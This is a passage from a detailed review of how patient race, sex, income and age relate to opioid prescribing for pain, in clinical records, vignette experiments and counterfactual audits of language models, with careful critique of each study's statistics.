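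Mental load is another condition that might bring out stereotypes, because a busy doctor has less attention to spare for correcting a first impression. Diana Burgess and colleagues gave 98 primary care physicians in the US Veterans Affairs system a case about a Black or a white patient with chronic pain. Half of the physicians had to do a second task under time pressure. The share of physicians who would prescribe an opioid depended on the physician's sex as well as on the patient's race and the mental load:

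| Physicians | Mental load | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | High | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Men | Low | 30.8% | 10.5% |
| Women | High | 39.1% | 15.8% |
| Women | Low | 28.6% | 21.7% |

Only the first row shows the expected gap, while the other three favor the Black patient. The 98 physicians were spread over eight combinations, so each percentage is based on an average of 12 people, and one physician's answer could move it by about 8 points. The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the study needed to be repeated before anyone relied on the result.

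A later experiment did not replicate this effect. In *The impact of patient race, patient socioeconomic status, and cognitive load* (Anastas, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 120 residents and fellows chose treatments for 12 virtual patients with chronic back pain. For half of the participants, a question about another patient's blood pressure medicine interrupted each case. Race did not significantly affect the number of treatments or the strength of the drugs, with or without interruptions. The interruptions may have been too mild, since they raised participants' ratings of their mental load only from 45 to 51 out of 100.

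Anastas and colleagues found that physicians prescribed stronger drugs to patients dressed for low-income jobs than to patients dressed for high-income ones. On a test of automatic associations, the physicians also tended to link low income with greater sensitivity to pain. Trawalter's explanation, that people assume hardship makes others feel less pain, would predict the opposite.

The physicians' racial attitudes did not explain their choices. In Hirsh's experiment, a test of racial attitudes found a moderate to strong average preference for white people, but participants' scores did not predict their treatment decisions. The physicians in Anastas's study slightly associated Black people with pain tolerance, but this made no measurable difference to what they prescribed.

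### Women and men with back pain

Experiments that vary the patient's sex have found clearer differences in recommendations for psychological treatment than for pain medicine. In *The influence of patient sex, provider sex, and sexist attitudes* (2014), also led by Hirsh, 98 clinicians rated treatments for 16 virtual patients with low back pain. They were more inclined to recommend antidepressants and a mental health referral for women than for men. These differences were significant only among female clinicians, and clinicians' scores on a sexism questionnaire did not explain them.

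The evidence is weak because both results were close to the threshold for significance. Finding a significant difference among female clinicians but not male ones also doesn't show that the two groups behaved differently. According to IASP, the clinicians also rated opioids and referral to a pain specialist, but the paper's abstract reports no sex difference in either. A higher antidepressant rating is hard to interpret because some antidepressants relieve chronic pain. The clinicians may have been dismissing women's pain as emotional, or they may have been offering them a useful drug.

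Schilter, Le Boudec and colleagues (2024), in *Gender-based differential management of acute low back pain in the emergency department*, hid their purpose more carefully. They told 231 Swiss hospital physicians that the study compared hospital doctors with general practitioners, and each physician saw only one patient, a man or a woman. About 91% of physicians who saw the woman prescribed a painkiller, compared with 94% of those who saw the man, which was not a significant difference. Physicians prescribed the higher dose of ibuprofen (600 mg) less often for the woman (34.0%) than for the man (47.2%, p = 0.04), and the lower dose somewhat more often.

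That one result is weak evidence, because the team made about 20 comparisons and would expect one to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. But the study could also have missed a real gap, because the team chose its sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, larger than the 7-point and 11-point gaps in opioid use that Schmidt and Chen found before adjustment.

Both experiments appear in the 2026 scoping review *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, which covers 21 studies and 3,694 clinicians. Nineteen of the studies used vignettes or virtual patients, and two used real patients. Clinicians recommended psychological treatment more often for women, and exercise and laboratory tests more often for men.

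The findings on medicines conflict. One study found that male clinicians gave men more medicine and higher doses, two found that female clinicians gave women higher doses, and others found no difference. Hirsh's is the only study in the review in which women were more likely to get antidepressants, so the review doesn't independently confirm that finding. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, which all came from North America and Europe.

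Guzikevits's experiment with nurses is more direct evidence of bias, though only in how they judged women's pain.

### Why are experiments more mixed than hospital records?

Small samples explain much of the inconsistency. If each physician judged one patient, an experiment would need about 480 physicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Pletcher's national data (31% versus 23%). Showing each participant several patients reduces the number needed, but most of these experiments would still often miss modest gaps. But sample size can't explain the null result in Tamayo-Sarver's experiment, which included 2,872 physicians.

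That result may plausibly reflect socially desirable answers, since a doctor who sees race mentioned in a questionnaire can easily decide to ignore it. Hoffman and colleagues similarly suggest that the trainees who rated the Black patient's pain higher may have been compensating for disparities they knew about. Tests of this explanation have not supported it, but they are weak. In Hirsh's virtual-patient experiment, participants who were aware of the purpose answered much like the others. In Anastas's study, scores on a questionnaire about wanting to look good were unrelated to treatment decisions. That questionnaire asks about everyday courtesy, and someone who scores low on it may still take care not to appear racist. Anastas's team also collected its data in 2021, when doctors were unusually aware of racial injustice.

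The third explanation is that the hospital records exaggerate the gap. Hirsh and colleagues point out that no study of records can account for every confounder, whereas an experiment holds everything else fixed. Confounding probably explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. Adjustment widened the racial gap in Jarman and colleagues' data, and patients' preferences and risk scores did not explain the gap in Engel-Rebitzer's trial.

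Vignettes also leave out some of the stages at which unequal treatment could arise. In a written case, the doctor reads a clear account of how bad the pain is, what the examination found and often that the patient has no relevant history. In a real visit, the doctor has to get this information from the patient, and may ask fewer questions or doubt the answers. A triage nurse may already have rated the patient as less urgent. If race affects treatment at those stages, medical records will show a gap that would not appear in an experiment, even if doctors treat the two patients identically when given the same written facts.

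## Does receiving fewer opioids mean receiving worse care?

A gap in prescribing shows that doctors treated two groups differently, but not which group they treated correctly. Researchers usually compare other groups with white patients, the largest group in most American data, and can easily treat the white rate as the standard of good care without arguing for it. Pletcher, for example, concluded that doctors were undertreating non-white patients because they prescribed them opioids at lower rates. Those rates alone are equally consistent with doctors overtreating white patients.

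Doctors can undertreat some patients and overtreat others at the same time. Suppose there are 100 white patients and 100 Black patients, and 30 in each group need an opioid. Doctors give one to 40 white patients, including 28 of those who need it, and to 25 Black patients, including 20 of those who need it. Ten Black patients and two white patients then go without an opioid they need, while 12 white patients and five Black patients get one they don't need. If doctors treated Black patients as they treat white patients, eight more Black patients would get an opioid they need, and seven more would get one they don't need.

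Researchers need a standard other than another group's prescribing rate to tell the two errors apart. They could use what works for the condition, what informed patients want, or how much pain and harm patients have after treatment. These standards sometimes conflict.

### The case for undertreatment

A lower opioid rate would do no harm if the patients were in less pain or got another treatment that worked as well. The evidence doesn't suggest that they were in less pain. Ly cites research in which minority patients' pain was at least as frequent and severe as white patients', and in the childbirth study described earlier, Black and Hispanic women reported more pain but got fewer opioids.

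There is also little sign that Black patients get better alternatives to opioids. Dowell and colleagues report that among patients taking opioids, doctors refer Black patients to pain specialists less often than white patients. They also say that insurance often doesn't fully cover non-drug treatments, such as massage or acupuncture, and that unresolved acute pain can become chronic.

Unmet preferences may also have consequences. Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues followed up patients from Engel-Rebitzer's emergency trial and found that 22% of Black patients and 15% of white patients had wanted an opioid but gone home without one. Three months later, patients answered a 17-item questionnaire about signs of opioid misuse. Of those with an unmet preference, 33% scored 9 or more, compared with 17% of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, race and satisfaction with treatment, an unmet preference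 was associated with scoring about 2 points higher.

The team suggests that some patients with untreated pain looked for opioids elsewhere. National figures in the CDC guideline make this plausible. In 2020, 65% of people who had misused prescription opioids said they had most recently done so mainly to relieve physical pain.

But doctors in this trial chose who got an opioid rather than assigning it at random, so the patients who went without may have differed from the rest in other ways. The questionnaire also covers emotional problems and poor response to medicines, so people still in pain could score higher without misusing anything.

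Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues also conclude that an unmet preference raised the risk only among Black patients, but their figures barely support this. In their main estimate, an unmet preference added 5.5 points more for Black patients than for white patients, but that estimate is for patients with a satisfaction rating of zero. At a rating of 7, the median for Black patients, the extra effect in the same model is less than 1 point. A simpler model put the extra effect at 2.4 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.3.

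### The case for overtreatment

The OPAL trial, published in 2023, tested whether opioids help people with recent back or neck pain. It recruited 347 patients at 157 clinics and emergency departments in Sydney (Rasouli, Narouze and Shanthanna, 2024, *Opioid Analgesia for Acute Low Back Pain and Neck Pain*). All got the usual recommended care. Half also got slow-release oxycodone for up to six weeks, at no more than 20 mg a day (30 morphine milligram equivalents), and the other half got a placebo.

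After six weeks, average pain was 2.78 out of 10 in the opioid group and 2.25 in the placebo group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to about 1 point in favor of the placebo. Doctors generally consider a change of 2 points meaningful, so the trial rules out a meaningful average benefit at six weeks. But Henry Barry, who reviewed the trial for family doctors, points out that averages can't show whether some patients respond better than others.

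Rasouli and colleagues list other weaknesses in the trial. It used a slow-release opioid, but American guidance recommends short-acting ones for acute pain. Only 58% of patients reported how much of the medicine they took, and half of those had taken at least 80% of it. About 70% of people with acute back pain recover within six weeks anyway, so any drug could add little benefit by then.

OPAL therefore provides little evidence about relief in the first hours, when emergency doctors make many of the decisions examined in studies of racial gaps. An earlier trial is closer to that situation because it studied emergency patients with back pain. According to *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain*, adding oxycodone with acetaminophen to the NSAID naproxen led to no better function after a week than naproxen alone, and caused more side effects.

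The same consensus paper reports that a year after treatment began in the OPAL trial, 20% of the opioid group and 10% of the placebo group were at risk of opioid misuse. This is better evidence about the drug's effect than Nguemeni Tiako's result, because OPAL assigned patients to the opioid or the placebo at random. But OPAL didn't test what happens when a doctor refuses to prescribe an opioid to a patient who wants one.

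*Effectiveness of Opioids for Low Back Pain* reviewed placebo-controlled trials lasting 8 to 12 weeks and found that in most of them, opioids gave some short-term relief from persistent back pain, though the amount varied. But the benefit may not last. Dowell and colleagues describe a year-long trial in which patients with chronic pain who started on opioids functioned no better than those who started on non-opioids, and had more pain.

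### Who went on to long-term use?

Ly's study of older Medicare patients with new back pain also measured long-term opioid use, defined as at least 180 days of prescribed opioids in the second year. After adjustment, 1.8% of white patients met this definition, compared with 1.4% of Black, 0.6% of Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.5% of Hispanic patients.

Healio's *Q&A* (2021) mistakenly calls this outcome "long-term opioid use disorder". Opioid use disorder is a diagnosis of addiction, but Ly measured only days of supply. Some long-term users may have been addicted, and others may have had lasting pain that the drug relieved. The result shows that white patients were more exposed to the risks of long-term use, but it doesn't show that they were harmed more.

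In the interview, Ly says the difference in prescribing may have led to more long-term use among white patients. The figures for Black patients fit this explanation. They were 13% less likely to get an opioid from the first doctor, and if long-term use fell in proportion, their rate would be about 1.5%, close to the actual 1.4%. But for Hispanic patients the same calculation gives 1.6%, three times the actual rate. Something after the first prescription must have mattered more for them, such as whether they wanted to continue or whether doctors renewed the drug.

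### Did lower prescribing protect Black Americans?

Some researchers argue that undertreatment spared many Black Americans from the first wave of the opioid epidemic, which involved prescription drugs. In *Trends in Black and White Opioid Mortality in the United States, 1979–2015*, Alexander, Kiang and Barbieri (2018) found that the opioid death rate among Black Americans stayed flat from 1994 to 2011. The rate among white Americans kept rising, and by 2010 it was twice the Black rate.

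Kiang calculated that 14,124 more Black Americans would have died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2017 if they had died at the same rate as white Americans (Frakt and Monkovic, 2019, *How Racial Bias May Have Saved 14,000 Black Lives*). The calculation assumes that the public response to the epidemic would have been the same, and does not account for any effect on heroin and fentanyl deaths.

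The 14,124 deaths measure the whole gap in mortality, including the part that doctors' bias did not cause. Drug companies marketed opioids most aggressively in white rural areas. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* adds that many young Black people in the 1990s may have avoided opioids after seeing what crack and AIDS did to older members of their communities.

The early gap in prescription opioid deaths may have been smaller than it appeared, because some death certificates didn't specify which opioid was involved. In 1999, certificates listed an unspecified opioid in 2.1 deaths per 100,000 Black Americans, compared with about 1 per 100,000 white Americans, and some of those drugs may have been prescription opioids. Still, lower exposure to prescription opioids very probably prevented some deaths, since the risk of overdose rises with the dose.

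Three clinicians replied in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The opioid crisis shows why racism in health care is always harmful* (2019). They argue that untreated pain harms people's wages, social lives and mental health, and that calling bias protective adds to the stigma against Black people with addiction. They also describe treating many patients who turned to street drugs because they couldn't get pain treatment. Counterfeit pills sold on the street may contain lethal amounts of fentanyl.

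Most of this reply is compatible with the claim about deaths, because a practice can prevent some overdoses and still do more harm than good. Frakt and Monkovic themselves write that the harm Black Americans have suffered from inferior health care far outweighs the benefit. The point about street drugs challenges the claim more directly, but national figures from the first wave don't show a large effect of this kind. Heroin deaths among Black Americans were roughly flat from 1995 to 2010.

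After 2010 the heroin death rate rose by about a third each year among both Black and white Americans, and fentanyl deaths rose later. By 2020 the overdose death rate was higher for Black Americans (36.8 per 100,000) than for white Americans (31.6), according to *Differences by race and ethnicity in drug use patterns, harm reduction practices*. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026) reports that both rates fell between those years, from 48.9 to 33.8 for Black Americans and from 33.1 to 24.7 for white Americans.

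Any protection that lower prescribing gives is now likely to be small. In 2024, synthetic opioids such as fentanyl were involved in 14.3 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 2.3 for the group that includes oxycodone, hydrocodone and morphine. The USC Schaeffer Center attributes much of the shift in deaths toward Black Americans to changes in the illegal drug supply and where people live. Access to addiction treatment matters too. The clinicians in the Inquirer cite a study in which Black patients were 77% less likely than white patients to get a prescription for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction.

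### The CDC guidelines and the cutbacks

The CDC's 2016 guideline advised primary care clinicians on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It excluded active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care, and its recommendations were voluntary. But many lawmakers, insurers and clinicians went beyond it. About half of states limited first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less. Some clinicians applied dose thresholds rigidly, extended the advice to cancer patients, or abruptly stopped long-term patients' opioids. Dowell and colleagues say these actions contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behavior.

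The 2022 guideline also covers acute pain, and excludes sickle cell disease in addition to cancer, palliative and end-of-life care. It moved specific doses out of the main recommendations so that fewer people would treat them as fixed limits. It says non-opioids work at least as well as opioids for acute back and neck pain, sprains, dental pain, kidney stones and migraine. It gives opioids an important role after severe injuries and major surgery, and for other severe acute pain that non-opioids can't treat.

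Overall prescribing rates don't clearly show that cuts in opioid prescribing affected Black patients most. In Thompson's emergency department data, which run to 2020, the racial gap stayed about the same while prescribing fell. Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues say the reduction disproportionately affected Black patients, but the study they cite covers only emergency department patients with sickle cell disease or cancer that had spread to bone.

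The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for patients already taking opioids. Dowell and colleagues cite one study in which doctors more often required regular visits and restricted early refills for Black patients than for white patients. In another, doctors were substantially more likely to stop a Black patient's opioids than a white patient's when there was evidence of misuse.

### The answer depends on the condition

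A lower opioid rate probably means worse care for patients with a broken femur, because the pain is usually severe and treatment is short. The gap between Hispanic and white patients with this injury is a concern. A lower rate probably also means worse care for children in severe pain from appendicitis. But not every fracture needs an opioid, since the CDC recommends NSAIDs for minor fracture pain.

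A lower rate is also hard to defend for cancer pain near the end of life. Unless hospitals and hospices made up the difference, the lower doses that English GPs prescribed to Black and South Asian patients probably left some of them in avoidable pain.

In Engel-Rebitzer's trial of patients with kidney stones or acute back pain, white patients got opioid prescriptions nearly three times as often as Black patients. For these conditions, the rate for Black patients may be closer to the CDC's standard, provided they got an NSAID or another effective treatment. But doctors gave opioids to white patients who didn't want them and withheld them from Black patients who did. That is unequal treatment even if the Black patients avoided some risk, but raising their rate to match the rate for white patients would not be a good remedy. The CDC advises doctors to discuss the benefits and risks with each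 patient before prescribing an opioid, which would make the patient's preference informed.

For chronic back pain, whether a lower opioid prescribing rate among Black patients means worse care depends on why the rate is lower. If doctors start fewer Black patients on opioids and offer them effective alternatives, those patients may lose little and avoid some harm. But the rate also falls when doctors more often cut off Black patients who have taken opioids for years, and those patients face withdrawal and a return of their pain.

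## What have audits of language models found?

Five counterfactual audits published between 2021 and 2026 tested whether language models' advice on pain treatment changes with the patient's identity, and their results conflict. GPT-3 was slightly more likely to refuse treatment to Black women. Ten later models offered more opioids to several marginalized groups. The other audits found no difference or no consistent one.

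### The first audits

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) contains 50 test cases in which a doctor should offer pain treatment. A clinical expert wrote them, and two other physicians checked a random selection. The cases cover cancer pain, other acute and chronic pain, and pain after surgery. Each ends by asking whether to give the patient a particular opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high. Each case has eight versions, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two sexes, and the patient in each version has a first name common in that group.

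They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models that simply continue a text. To get usable answers, they began each prompt with three solved examples, one for each possible answer (no opioid, a low dose and a high dose).

Logé and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to "No", rather than counting its answers. For GPT-3, this probability averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men, the highest and lowest of the eight groups. They describe this as a 7% higher chance of refusal, which is correct in relative terms, but the gap is 1.8 percentage points. The probability never reached 50%, so GPT-3 would have treated every patient if it always gave its most likely answer.

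The differences were small but consistent across cases. Of the 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight groups, 13 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. GPT-2 had a different pattern, in which Asian men fared worst. Its probability of refusal was 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points higher for them than for Hispanic men.

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) used the notes of 40 real patients with abdominal pain, back pain, headache, or muscle or joint pain. They removed race and sex from each note and then made 12 versions of it, one for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, which gave 480 cases. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini rated each patient's pain and wrote a full treatment plan. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings, the choice of opioid, its dose or how early it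 came in the plan.

The two models did differ from each other. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini was also more likely to rate pain as "severe", but the reported odds ratio of 0.57 implies the opposite. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, a release from the researchers' own institution, supports the odds ratio, reporting that GPT-4 most often rated pain as severe and Gemini most often rated it as moderate.

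In the release, the first authors call the results reassuring. But each model was given only 80 cases per racial group, and a simple comparison of 80 Black and 80 white patients would usually miss a gap of 10 percentage points, which is about the size of many of the gaps in emergency departments.

### Race, housing and income

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested far more cases and identities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 1,000 descriptions of patients in acute pain, half of them with cancer, and two physicians checked them. Each case had 34 versions. The control called the person only "patient", and the other 33 added labels for race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity, alone or in combination. Ten models answered ten questions about each version, giving 3.4 million answers, including 340,000 choices of pain treatment.

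The table gives some of the odds ratios for recommending an opioid to patients without cancer, compared with the control.

| Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 |
| Unhoused | 1.64 |
| White and unhoused | 1.61 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 |
| White and gay or lesbian | 1.21 |
| Low-income | 0.78 |
| Middle-income | 0.72 |

Housing mattered much more than race. Dividing the odds ratio for Black unhoused patients (1.73) by the one for white unhoused patients (1.61) gives about 1.07, and the same Black-white comparison among gay and lesbian patients gives 1.08. Omar and colleagues conclude that the models recommend significantly more opioids to Black people, but the significant results they list for Black patients all combine race with another label, and the models also recommended more opioids for white patients with the same labels than for the control.

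The odds ratios also make the gaps look larger than they are. The models recommended an opioid for 37.7% of control patients without cancer and 41.0% of Black unhoused patients, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Those rates give an odds ratio of 1.15. The reported odds ratio of 1.73 is higher because the statistical model estimates the effect within each case, and in many cases the label can change the answer very little.

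Suppose the chance of an opioid is 2% in one case, 50% in a second and 98% in a third. Multiplying the odds by 1.73 raises these to 3%, 63% and 99%. The average chance rises from 50% to 55%, although the odds rose by 73% in every case.

Among patients with cancer in Omar's audit, the models recommended an opioid for 79.5% of controls and 84.8% of Black unhoused patients. The paper's abstract mentions rates above 90%, but the highest in its table is 84.8%. American cancer clinics show a gap in the other direction. According to AJMC's *Data Reveal Racial Disparities in Oncology Pain Prescribing*, 35% of white, 32% of Black and 28% of Asian patients with breast cancer got prescriptions for strong opioids. The overall levels aren't comparable, because all the patients in Omar's audit were in pain and the audit counted weaker opioids too.

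The models also gave unhoused patients higher risk scores. The score is the average of three ratings on 10-point scales: the risk of addiction, the risk of drug-seeking, and how unlikely the patient is to follow the treatment plan. In cases without cancer, the score was 2.84 for the control and 4.27 for unhoused patients. About two-thirds of that increase came from the rating for not following the treatment plan, though the addiction rating was higher too.

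These ratings don't explain who got more opioids. Low-income and unhoused patients both had higher risk scores than the control, but low-income patients got fewer opioids and unhoused patients got more. Black transgender women had the lowest drug-seeking rating of any group and also got more opioids than the control. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models may associate homelessness with a history of opioid use, and note that the extra opioids for unhoused patients did not come with a matching increase in follow-up.

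The largest gap was on a question about psychological stress rather than drugs. When asked whether stress was affecting the pain of patients without cancer, the models answered yes for 84% of Black unhoused patients, 49% of controls and 39% of white patients. A doctor who accepted a yes might not look as hard for a physical cause.

The models gave nearly identical pain scores to every group, but this may not be evidence of fair assessment, because each case stated the patient's own pain rating and the models may have copied it. When Young and Matthews ran a pilot with stated ratings, two of four models repeated the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers.

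### A score that counts drugs

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, studied how a model's training text affects its prescribing. They trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) and three collections of text. One collection, HC4, contains mostly medical and scientific papers. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, contain general text, mostly from the web. The models have 124 to 179 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3 has about a thousand times as many.

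Models this small produce fluent sentences but contain little medical knowledge. In the paper's examples, one model prescribes an antibiotic for a man with chest pain, and another prescribes him a heart-lung transplant.

The team took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentions the pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They then measured how likely each model was to continue with the name of a given drug. The Net Bias Prescription Score summarizes the results for one label, such as "Black", in three steps:

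1. For each prompt and drug, divide the drug's probability after the labelled prompt by its probability after the same prompt without the label.
2. Take the median of these ratios over all prompts (72 for each racial group) and test whether the label makes a significant difference.
3. Count the drugs whose probability rose significantly (M_over) and those whose probability fell significantly (M_under), then subtract: score = M_over − M_under.

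The team tested nine opioids, so the opioid score runs from −9 to +9. The table shows the calculation for three of the nine models.

| Model and training text | Label | Opioids raised | Opioids lowered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | Black | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | White | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Mistral, FineWeb | Black | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Mistral, FineWeb | White | 2 | 3 | −1 |
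| Llama-3, HC4 | Black | 7 | 0 | +7 |
| Llama-3, HC4 | White | 4 | 1 | +3 |

In the first row, Black and white patients both score −7. Mentioning either race lowers the probability of most opioids in this model, perhaps because ordinary text seldom mentions race just before naming a drug. The score compares each label with no label, so a low score for Black patients doesn't show that the model undertreats them relative to white patients. Showing that would require directly comparing the Black and white versions of each prompt.

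The score also ignores the size of each change. A model that lowers the probability of seven opioids by 1% each could score −7, while one that halves the probability of morphine and leaves the others unchanged would score −1. Two groups can therefore have equal scores even when the model's probabilities for them differ. A lower probability for particular drug names also does not mean that the patient would get no treatment, since the model may phrase the sentence differently.

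The results for sex have no consistent direction. Opioid scores are higher for women in four models, higher for men in four, and tied at +9 in one. Both sexes usually score above zero, possibly because the control prompts end with "They were prescribed", a less common way to write about one patient.

Maslenkova and colleagues also tested age, which the other audits did not. The opioid scores for elderly patients depend on the training text:

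| Training text | GPT-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 (medical and scientific) | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| SlimPajama (general) | +3 | 0 | +5 |
| FineWeb (general) | +4 | 0 | +1 |

In the models trained on medical text, more opioids fell in probability than rose when the prompt described the patient as elderly, which fits the advice that doctors read about falls and delirium. The scores can be compared across ages only roughly, because each one compares an age group with prompts that give no age. Elderly patients scored lower than young adults in all three models trained on medical text, but in only three of the six trained on general text.

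The models trained on medical text scored +5, +5 and +3 for children. One of the nine opioids is codeine, which is unsafe for young children, so a higher score for children can reflect a dangerous recommendation. The audit did not cover doses, so it can't show whether a model adjusts them properly for age.

### Does the model change its answer anyway?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks its words partly at random. The noise floor is how often this happens. Without knowing the noise floor, an auditor who finds that changing a patient's race changes 19% of the answers can't tell whether race had any effect.

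Young and Matthews (not the Young of the 2024 study) measured the noise floor directly. They first tested four models whose weights anyone can download, using six new cases that ranged from a broken femur to a migraine. A language model drafted the cases, and no clinician reviewed them. The table shows how often the choice for or against a strong opioid differed between two runs of the same prompt, and between a run for a white man and a run for another patient. These figures come from prompts that stated the patient's race and sex.

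| Model | Same patient, two runs | White man and another patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Changing the patient therefore added less than 2 percentage points to the changes that happened anyway. Opioid decisions may be especially unstable. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues that compared pairs of identical runs of a clinical AI agent. The agent changed its action in 17.9% of pairs when the decision involved caution with controlled substances, and in 2.2% when it involved moving a patient to intensive care.

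The second part of the study tested a larger panel, 17 models in 24 configurations, on the six new cases and the 50 Q-Pain cases. Configurations of the same model differed in settings such as whether step-by-step reasoning was on. The panel included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Chinese models. The commercial models were small and cheap, and well behind their developers' best by November 2026. Together the two parts produced 58,080 answers in a short fixed format.

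Young and Matthews compared seven identities with a white man on pain ratings, opioid offers and doses. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, no identity's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

A weaker correction, applied to small sets of comparisons within each configuration, left six significant differences, all favoring Black patients. Four were pain ratings that were 0.15 to 0.17 points higher. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid in 84% of its answers about white men and in about 94% of those about Black men and Black women. This 10-point gap is as large as many of those among human clinicians, but in the opposite direction. It appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. When names conveyed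 race instead, every group's rate of opioid offers in this configuration was within 5 points of the rate for white men.

The study is less conclusive about opioids than about pain ratings. The first part had six cases, so it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The Q-Pain cases narrow the range of possible gaps, but 9 of the 17 configurations that answered them offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so another group's rate could be at most 5 points higher.

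Gemma 3 gave slightly higher pain ratings to every other group than to white men, but the difference came almost entirely from one name. The study used two names for each group in the six new cases. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points above those of one white man, Greg Baker, and only 0.01 above those of the other, Todd Walsh. An audit with one name per group could have reported the effect of a single name as a racial difference.

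Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for a white man in 6% of its answers, while Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. The same model's answers could also vary with how it was run. A copy of Gemma 3 running on an outside company's servers recommended the high dose in 31% of its answers, compared with 6% for a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The two copies also differed in software and prompt format, so the compression may not be the cause. DeepSeek offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on than with it off.

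A hospital's choice of software could therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race would. The expert who wrote the Q-Pain cases designed both doses to be acceptable. But a model that almost always recommends the high dose exposes patients to more risk than one that almost never does, even if it treats every race equally.

### Do the models lean the same way as clinicians?

The table compares the direction of each audit's findings with the clinical record.

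| Evidence | Black compared with white patients | Women compared with men | Older compared with younger adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | Usually fewer opioids, with little or no gap in some settings | Usually slightly fewer opioids for similar pain | Fewer opioids to take home; mixed results in the emergency department |
| Logé and colleagues, GPT-3 | Slightly more likely to refuse treatment | Slightly more likely to refuse treatment | Not tested |
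| Young and colleagues | No difference found | No difference found | Not tested |
| Omar and colleagues | Slightly more opioids when combined with some other labels | Not among the main results | Not tested |
| Maslenkova and colleagues | Direction varies by model | Direction varies by model | Elderly patients score lower than young adults after training on medical text; mixed after training on general text |
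| Young and Matthews | No difference after full correction; the few within-model differences favor Black patients | No consistent difference | Not tested |

Only GPT-3 leaned the same way as clinicians on both race and sex. It was also more likely to refuse treatment to Hispanic and Asian women than to white men. Among Maslenkova's models, those trained on general text tended to make opioids less likely for Asian patients, as clinicians often do, while those trained on medical text tended to make them more likely. So a model can learn the human pattern from text, but it doesn't always, even when the text is medical.

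Vignette experiments with doctors are more comparable to audits of language models than hospital records are. In the largest of these experiments, Tamayo-Sarver's, emergency physicians chose opioids almost equally often for each race. Doctors can thus appear nearly as even-handed as the models when both judge written cases, so a model that treats written cases equally hasn't been shown to do better than a doctor does with real patients.

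### Why do the results conflict?

The type of model partly explains why audits have found different results. GPT-2, GPT-3 and Maslenkova's nine models only learned to predict text. Developers train newer models further, to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Young and Matthews think this extra training has removed the most direct forms of bias, at least in short, simple tasks. The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Omar's team tested in 2025 could answer detailed clinical questions and still treated some groups differently.

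The gaps the audits found are also closer in size than their conclusions suggest. The largest gap between any two groups in GPT-3's probabilities was 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between the control and Black unhoused patients without cancer in Omar and colleagues' audit was 3.3. Both teams could detect such small gaps because Logé and colleagues read the probabilities directly, which avoids the noise of individual answers, and Omar and colleagues had 5,000 treatment choices for each label among patients without cancer.

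Young and Matthews had 150 pairs of answers for each comparison on the Q-Pain cases. They estimated that a gap the size of GPT-3's would have been too small to detect reliably in 27 of the 34 combinations of configuration and cue. In the other seven, the offers hardly varied. Their null result is therefore good evidence against a large gap in opioid offers, but weak evidence against a gap of 2 points.

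Audits also differ in their reference patient. Omar's and Maslenkova's teams used an unlabelled patient, while Young and Matthews used a white man. If a model offers opioids to 38% of unlabelled patients and 41% of both Black and white patients, Black patients' treatment differs from the reference under the first method but not the second.

The small differences in favor of Black patients were weaker when a name was the only cue to race. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that developers' training teaches models to take care when a prompt states a patient's race, which would explain the weaker effect. They also cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

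The type of case limits what an audit can find. Every open Q-Pain case calls for an opioid, so a model that offers one to nearly everybody will look fair. In Omar's study, about 38% of the answers for patients without cancer offered an opioid, which left more room for a label to change the decision. The answer format can matter too, since a short fixed answer gives a model less opportunity to express a stereotype than a long explanation.

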